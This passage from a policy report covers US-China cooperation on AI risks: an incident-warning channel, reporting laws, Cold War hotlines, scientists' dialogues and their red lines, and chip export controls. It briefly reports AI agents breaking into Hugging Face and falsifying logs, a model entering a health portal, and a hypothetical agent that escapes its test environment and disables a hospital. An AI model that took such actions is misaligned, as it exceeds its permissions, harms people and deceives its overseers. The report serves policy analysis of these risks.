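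Open-weight models make this harder. A company can monitor a model it runs on its own servers, but it usually cannot monitor a copy that someone else has downloaded. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so if someone in Brazil built an agent on one of them, Beijing might have nobody to ask about it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the issues the two governments need to settle for their talks to succeed.

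#### The company tells its government

Triolo's point that each government first needs a domestic reporting system applies at this stage. Both countries have parts of one.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
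| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | Incidents above a set level of severity | The Cyberspace Administration, or the police and the sector's regulator for critical infrastructure | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure |

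California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case the developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The American laws apply to developers, while the Chinese measures apply to whoever operates the affected network. A Chinese hospital would have to report a serious breakdown within hours, but a Chinese developer whose agent damaged a hospital abroad might have no clear duty to report it under the measures, because the developer's own network would be working normally. China also requires generative AI providers to report illegal use of their services that they discover, but that rule mainly addresses misuse by customers.

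California's law has a different gap. Its provision on loss of control covers an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, which would exclude both of the summer's break-ins. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe, and it might apply to the falsified logs at Hugging Face. California may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. In autumn 2026, AI developers had no comparable federal duty to report incidents, so the White House, which made the agreement with Beijing, might depend on a state office or a company's goodwill to learn of them. Goodwill is sometimes enough, as when OpenAI gave public accounts of both break-ins.

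#### The government decides whether it is serious enough

Specialists disagree about what should trigger a warning. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent's proposal in Manhattan referred to national security events. The table applies these three tests to the summer's incidents and to a hypothetical accident at a hospital.

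| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | National security event (US proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in the Australian health portal | No, because the portal was in Australia | Probably not | Probably not for the US or China |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| American agent disables a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |

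Under Chan's test, the two governments might have exchanged no warnings in the summer of 2026. Triolo's test would have produced at least one, and possibly many more, because unauthorised access is common and often harmless. A low threshold makes each warning less alarming and gives officials practice, but it also requires companies and governments to admit far more mistakes.

Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A government can warn its rival about an accident, but it would be very unlikely to announce an attack it had ordered. It could warn about an attack by criminals using a model from one of its companies, but the other government would have to believe that the attackers were criminals. Sisson also said that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical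 infrastructure.

#### An office sends the warning and another replies

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI has such staff, but they usually test AI systems rather than answer urgent calls. China's Cyberspace Administration already receives incident reports. It is also a censor and regulator with close ties to the Communist Party's leadership, so American companies may not want it to receive their technical details. The Treasury and the Ministry of Commerce, whose officials took part in the talks, have no obvious expertise in malfunctioning AI agents.

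Permanent staff would also help the channel survive an election. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department position behind it survived the change of administration in Washington, and attributes this mainly to how the government had staffed the channel.

The governments have published nothing about replies to warnings. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A simple reply could be useful if the receiving government confirmed that it had the message, said what damage it had seen and named someone for technical staff to call. It might also say whether it was treating the event as an accident, though it would probably not want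 to commit itself in the first hour.

### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose a company in California is training an agent that leaves its test environment and disables the computers of a large hospital in Chengdu. It is 9 a.m. on Monday in China and Sunday evening in California. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances take emergency patients elsewhere.

If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, its managers have to report the failure by 10 a.m. By midday officials in Beijing may know that the traffic came from American servers, but not why. The company has noticed nothing unusual. On Wednesday an engineer finds records of the agent's activity, and the company's lawyers ask whether anyone in Chengdu was hurt. California's provision on loss of control applies only if someone was. In that case, if nobody is still in danger, the company has 15 days to report the incident to a state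 office. That office then has to decide whether to tell Washington, which has to decide whether to tell Beijing.

In this case Beijing would have an urgent question long before Washington had a warning to send. So the channel has to carry enquiries as well as notifications, and Bessent's description does not clearly include enquiries. American officials would also need to know whom to call at each company, and each company would need someone able to answer. Even a reply such as "we don't know yet, we are checking with our laboratories" might persuade Beijing to wait before retaliating.

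If the countries were reversed and a Chinese agent had shut down an American hospital, China's government could probably identify the developer quickly once it decided to look, because it has much more power than the US government to demand information from its companies. Getting permission to admit what had happened might take longer. An official at the Cyberspace Administration would be very unlikely to tell Washington that a Chinese company was responsible without approval from far above.

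### Reasons to stay silent

#### Secrecy

An honest warning about an AI incident may reveal secrets. To explain how an AI agent got into a hospital's computer systems, the American government might have to disclose what an unreleased model can do or describe a weakness in software that many American hospitals also use. If American intelligence agencies learned of a Chinese accident by monitoring Chinese networks, even asking about it could expose the monitoring. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but will last only if the governments find a way to protect sensitive information. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hinder even that.

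#### Doubt about who is responsible

American officials would not want to accept responsibility for the Chengdu failure on Monday if the agent might belong to a criminal group renting American servers. Finding out for certain could take a week or more, as OpenAI's investigation did. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a first message does not count as an admission of responsibility and that either side may correct it later.

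#### Fear of blame

A government that warns its rival about an incident also gives that rival evidence to use against it. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials who read this may expect the United States to cite any accident China admits when it next argues for chip controls. American officials similarly worry about how Chinese state media would present an American failure. Companies may also fear lawsuits and lost customers.

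#### What silence would come to mean

Once the channel exists, the absence of a warning is also evidence of whether a failure is an accident or an attack. In the Chengdu case, suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of an accident at 60% and of an attack at 40%. It assumes that Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one after 10% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the failure is an accident rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.04), or about 92%. If none arrives, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36), or 25%.

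The numbers are invented to illustrate a real danger. Washington might be able to warn Beijing after only 20% of accidents, because companies notice them late and report them slowly. If Beijing knew this, the lack of a warning would hardly change its view, and it would put the chance of an accident at 57%. The worst case is that Beijing believes the American reporting system works much better than it does. The two governments could avoid this without revealing secrets by telling each other what their companies have to report and how long reporting takes.

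### What the older hotlines suggest

The AI incident channel is usually compared to the line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, diplomats' communications were very slow. According to an article in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, staff at the Soviet embassy in Washington gave their messages to a telegraph runner and could only pray that he would be quick. The new line carried written messages, so leaders had time to translate them and think before they answered. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The purpose of an AI incident channel would be the same, to explain an alarming event before the other side draws the wrong conclusion.

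The closer precedent is a September 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union already had a hotline, and the agreement set out what to use it for. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless. They also agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk.

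The 1971 agreement covers several points missing from the American and Chinese statements of 2026, including what triggers a message and what the owner of the weapon has to do. It also covers "unexplained" incidents, which allowed a government to send a message before it knew who was responsible. An AI version could use similar wording, but the trigger would be harder to define because a hospital's computers can fail for many ordinary reasons, whereas a possible nuclear explosion is rare and obvious.

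The United States and China also have older hotlines. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, the link between their presidents dates to April 1998, and the two countries agreed to set up a defence telephone line in February 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In May 2023 the Pentagon said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior defence officials since 2021.

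The balloon incident is a good comparison for an AI accident. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and the United States said it was there to spy. The two militaries had a line, but neither was obliged to answer it. A foreign AI agent found in a government network would cause the same argument over whether it was there by accident or on purpose, and the government that built or hosted it would have the same reason to avoid an embarrassing call.

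The episode does not show that Beijing would always ignore the AI channel. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an analyst named Zhao says that China typically prefers private, direct, bilateral communication when it is worried about escalation. Beijing may not have been very worried about a balloon that the Americans had already shot down. If Zhao is right, the channel would be most useful in the gravest incidents and least reliable in moderately serious ones, where Beijing might show its anger by not answering.

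There is little evidence on how well hotlines work, because crises are rare and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without one. *Call me maybe*, a research report on hotlines, finds a clear theory of how they could help but high uncertainty about whether they do. The report also points out that the United States and China already have hotlines. This supports a cheaper option that Lawfare mentions, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. The governments would not need to build new equipment, but they would still have to decide which incidents to report and find people who understand them.

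Two papers propose ways to make officials more likely to answer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel limited to technical information, with regular exchanges outside emergencies so that staff are used to it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend standing talks modelled on the two militaries' consultations about safety at sea, which began with a 1998 agreement. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime talks have a mixed record. Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

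Regular use would also allow the governments to start with incidents that are no longer secret. American officials could explain the Hugging Face break-in to their Chinese counterparts, including when each organisation learned of it and whom it told. Since OpenAI has already published much of this, the Americans would reveal little new information, and both sides would find out whether their offices could handle a warning.

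## Talks among scientists, former officials and companies

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice proposed international agreements that would commit national AI safety authorities to incident reporting. The governments agreed on an incident channel two years later. Private experts can discuss subjects their governments avoid, and participants often describe such talks as groundwork for official ones, which is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it.

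### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Venice meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series that four scientists founded in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced the first meeting in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

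| Meeting | Partners of the organisers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, the Ditchley Foundation | Compulsory registration of powerful models, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
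| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety tests for advanced models, red lines that an international body helps to verify |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint efforts to prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

Most participants are academics. The signatories in Beijing also included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

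In Shanghai the scientists had discussed AI systems that deceive their developers, but at the London meeting they concentrated on what criminals and terrorists could do with AI. In their statement, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on the levels of hacking ability at which AI systems must be tested before release, and to put those levels in a legal agreement. They also asked leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, to coordinate. This is an easier subject for rivals because neither government wants criminals to be able to shut down its hospitals.

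The known funders are American foundations. In *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, describes two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the dialogues. The forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. It is unclear what the Chinese partner institutes contributed.

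### The Beijing red lines

In Beijing the scientists proposed five limits, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should need people's explicit approval and help before it can copy or improve itself.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
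- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, by itself, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The scientists wanted governments to enforce these limits by registering large models and closing their markets to countries with weaker rules. In Venice they added that developers should have to show authorities in their own countries that a system will not breach such limits, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

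No government or company is known to have adopted any of the five red lines as a ban. Zhipu AI has the closest link to them of any company. Two months after its chief executive signed the red lines, it joined 15 other developers in making voluntary pledges at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether their models can help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research, the subjects of three of the red lines. When a model reaches one of their thresholds, they usually add stronger safeguards and do not ban it. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework that uses the term "red lines".

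Governments have named some of the same dangers without forbidding them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, on AI's "recursive self-improvement". MIRI, an American institute that wants strict international limits on AI, chose the quotations because they were encouraging, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese policy. The red line on power seeking has had the least visible effect on policy, perhaps because there is no agreed way to measure when an AI seeks power "unduly".

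In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs. It is debatable whether they crossed a red line, and no authority was responsible for deciding. The red line on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and the one on deception covers only systems that can consistently mislead people.

### Former officials and companies

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. The participants include former officials, who know more about how militaries make decisions than most computer scientists do. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired general who was then Brookings' president, led the early rounds, which covered, among other subjects, whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. The two institutes later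 published a shared glossary of AI terms, which seems useful given the confusion over "involved" and "major" after the Shenzhen summit.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The experts came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. The participants discussed technical cooperation, but no joint text is known. It is unclear who paid for the meetings. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, so the Western companies were not really talking to their Chinese competitors.

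### Which subjects the two countries already agree on

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which future talks could build. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they concerned. Two authors independently rated the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion.

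| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, systems that are fragile or hard to interpret | Testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, disclosure, risk assessments, limits on data and computing power |

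Rivals agree most on subjects where they have least to lose. An American official has no reason to object if Chinese chatbots become more reliable. On dangerous capabilities, both countries' documents mention chemical weapons but treat the problem differently. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested whether models produced text about hazardous chemicals, and classed such text as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were asking whether a model made a weapon easier to build than the internet already did. Both governments could therefore truthfully report that they had tested for chemical risks, even though their tests had told them different things.

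The study quickly became dated. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, including many from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The study also did not formally measure how consistently the researchers sorted the passages. The researchers acknowledge that the subjects on which two countries agree are not necessarily the ones they most need to discuss.

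Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different forums for different subjects. Governments would handle national security tests and efforts to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Standards bodies could discuss the safety of commercial products, and Track 2 talks could try out newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI.

### Why verification is safer to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered what a country might lose by doing safety research with a rival. They did not run an experiment but reasoned from past cases and the technical details of each field. They identify four dangers:

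- The research makes the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It helps the rival catch up.
- It reveals other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
- It gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They consider research on verification and shared protocols safer than joint infrastructure or evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as a developer's declaration that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power. An inspector who confirms the declaration does not learn how to train a better model.

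Finding out what a model can do requires techniques for getting its best performance. One of these, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers then built it into some of their products. If American and Chinese researchers shared their best methods for measuring a model's hacking ability, they would also show each other how to get a model to hack better. Other safety research has a similar side effect. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also makes it a better product.

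Verification still carries risks. Inspectors at a data centre might see its security systems, and a country that helped design the inspection software could hide a flaw that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft but limited what they could see by requiring certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

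Shared protocols are low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. One of the paper's examples is a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel agreed on in September 2026 still lacks.

The ranking seems right, but verification is only useful once there is an agreement to verify, and the two governments have not agreed on any limit on AI that an inspector could check. Researchers can prepare the tools in advance, as American and Soviet scientists did when they jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions, but the tools may go unused for a long time.

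### Joint scientific work

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is the largest joint project. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each named a representative to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts, who included Yao, Zhang and Russell, had full control over the content.

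The United States and China were among the 30 countries that worked on the interim edition in 2024. But the American government refused to back the 2026 edition, while China supported it, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). This is a personal newsletter, so it is a weak source, though the refusal would be consistent with the American vote against the UN panel's members that same month.

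The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions worked on the first edition in 2025. The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes research on loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations. Such infrastructure could reduce one of the dangers described above if it let two countries test a model without revealing their test questions. The list does not commit anyone to do the research.

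China had no obvious counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes until the China AI Safety and Development Association was founded in February 2025. The association is a network of existing institutes and cannot regulate companies. That July it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The newsletter also reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April, warned at the conference that self-improving AI could escape human control.

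### Whether the talks prepared official statements

Zhang Ya-Qin makes the strongest claim for the dialogues in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), where he says that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. But he does not name any of these policies, and as a founder of the series he has an interest in its success.

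The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines when the scientists presented them. But nine weeks later, at the official talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The officials who met the scientists may not have been the ones at the Geneva talks, or they may just have been polite.

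The timing also leaves it unclear whether the scientists influenced governments. They released their first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before governments issued the Bletchley Declaration. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) puts passages from the two texts side by side, and both texts warn of misuse and loss of control. But diplomats would have drafted most of the declaration by then, and these ideas were already common among AI researchers. The scientists had met earlier in October and could have influenced officials privately, though no official has said so.

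In April 2026 Steven Kelly and Mark Beall, both former American officials, and the researcher Karson Elmgren spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they call this "quiet preparatory work" for serious dialogue. They mention that, during their trip, The Wall Street Journal confirmed that AI was on the agenda for Trump and Xi's May summit. The trip is therefore unlikely to have put AI on the agenda, though it may have helped officials think about what to discuss.

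In July 2026 Xi made his first known public remarks about the risk of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The speech came almost three years after the Ditchley meeting, and its meaning is uncertain. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power. Scientists may have helped bring the subject to Xi's attention, but Zheng's briefing in 2025 and the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model are more direct explanations.

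The unofficial talks probably made some ideas familiar to officials before they needed them, but no draft, memoir or official testimony supports a stronger claim. If the talks had been decisive, we would expect governments to have agreed first on what the scientists asked for most insistently, which was registration of powerful models, red lines and a third of research budgets spent on safety. Instead, the governments agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and a channel for incidents. The Venice proposals do include incident reporting, but the break-ins of summer 2026 and the old nuclear hotlines are enough to explain the channel.

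### Whether participants already agree or give away secrets

Critics can object that these talks mostly attract people who already agree, and the lists of signatories support this objection. Of the 24 people who signed the Beijing statement, ten also signed those from Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements. The two studies also come from people connected to these talks, since Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio and Carnegie's Scott Singer co-wrote the second. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to Carnegie's page on Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

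Participants in these talks may also have different priorities from governments. Before a UN dialogue in July 2026, organisers asked governments, companies, researchers and others what mattered most. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others chose safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua's security centre describes "a profound paradox" behind the apparent consensus at successive conferences.

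The best reply is that participants can persuade people who don't attend the talks. Chinese officials tend to suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on AI, but they have less reason to when Yao or Zhang warns of the same dangers. This works only if the scientists have access to decision-makers. The Chinese participants evidently have some, since the group met senior officials in both Beijing and Shanghai.

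The other worry is that Americans will give away useful knowledge. A three-day meeting reveals little more if participants discuss published work, because researchers in the two countries already publish together more than those of any other pair. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Private conversations with company employees are riskier because employees know methods that their companies have not published. In 2024, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams wrote a guide to what such dialogues can cover without leaking sensitive information. But keeping to safe topics makes some risks harder to demonstrate, especially those discussed at the London meeting. An expert who can't describe how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen will find it harder to convince a sceptical colleague that the danger is real.

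## Chip export controls during the talks

While American and Chinese officials were discussing the risks of AI, the United States was restricting China's access to the chips it needs to build AI. American officials have repeatedly told China that these controls are not up for negotiation, but Chinese officials have often raised them anyway. The United States seems to have held back some controls because of upcoming meetings, which suggests that cooperation can get in the way of competition. There is hardly any evidence that a new control has stopped a meeting.

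### What the controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. The controls also apply outside the United States, because Washington claims jurisdiction over products made with American software and machines. The Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the chips designed by the American firm Nvidia, for example, uses both.

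Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the official reasons for the controls, which are that China could use the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The same chips can run a chatbot or simulate a missile, and a seller cannot easily tell how a buyer will use them, so the controls cover civilian buyers too. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, argued more broadly that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, in a speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). On that argument, slowing China's civilian AI is part of the controls' purpose.

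Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits. The 2022 rules depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on computing power relative to chip size, and it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, which has far less computing power than its best chips but has fast memory that helps it run finished models.

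In December 2024 the Biden administration tried to stop China from making its own advanced chips. It restricted more chipmaking equipment and added over 140 entities to its export blacklist (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*). A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced.

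### The H20, the H200 and Busan

The Trump administration first tightened the controls, requiring a licence in April 2025 for Nvidia's H20 chip, which in practice stopped sales to China. It reversed that decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it. Singh (2025), in *Tech curbs?*, cites a Financial Times report that the administration had also told BIS to hold back on new controls to avoid endangering trade talks and a meeting with Xi. Twenty security experts and former officials objected that the H20 was better than the more restricted H100 at running AI models.

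That autumn the administration issued a new control anyway, then suspended it. Blacklisted Chinese companies had been able to buy restricted goods through subsidiaries that were not on the list. The "affiliates rule" of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electric motors, missiles and many other products. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi.

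Trump and Xi met on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Trump said he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but the two governments announced no AI talks.

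On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older chip than Blackwell but much more powerful than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Under one of the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller can ship China no more than half as many of any such chip as it ships to American customers. But by the end of the Beijing summit in May, none of the ten approved Chinese buyers had received an H200, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026).

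### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips they were not allowed to buy. A data centre in Malaysia could install thousands of Nvidia chips and let a developer in Beijing train a model on them over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power this way, because it was a service and the customer received no chip, software or technology.

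The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, now requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting conditions. The document also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

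BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, nearly three times the limit. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS adds together data centres that share work, so a Chinese company can't get around the limit by splitting one training run between them. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected places to run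 finished models.

According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will consider licence applications case by case rather than impose a ban, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority.

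### How China has responded

#### Minerals

China's strongest countermeasure is its control over materials that American manufacturers find hard to replace. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and banned their sale to the United States the day after the United States issued its December 2024 rules. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 resembled America's approach, since they covered some foreign products containing Chinese material. China also planned to review exports case by case if the buyer wanted them for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

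These controls gave China more bargaining power than its protests had. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, which it had justified on national security grounds, as part of a deal to get rare earths. China's suspension of the gallium and germanium ban was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

#### Refusing American chips and making its own

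Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington allows. In July 2025, soon after Trump reversed his decision on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the agency had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. This pressure helps explain why the H200s have not been delivered.

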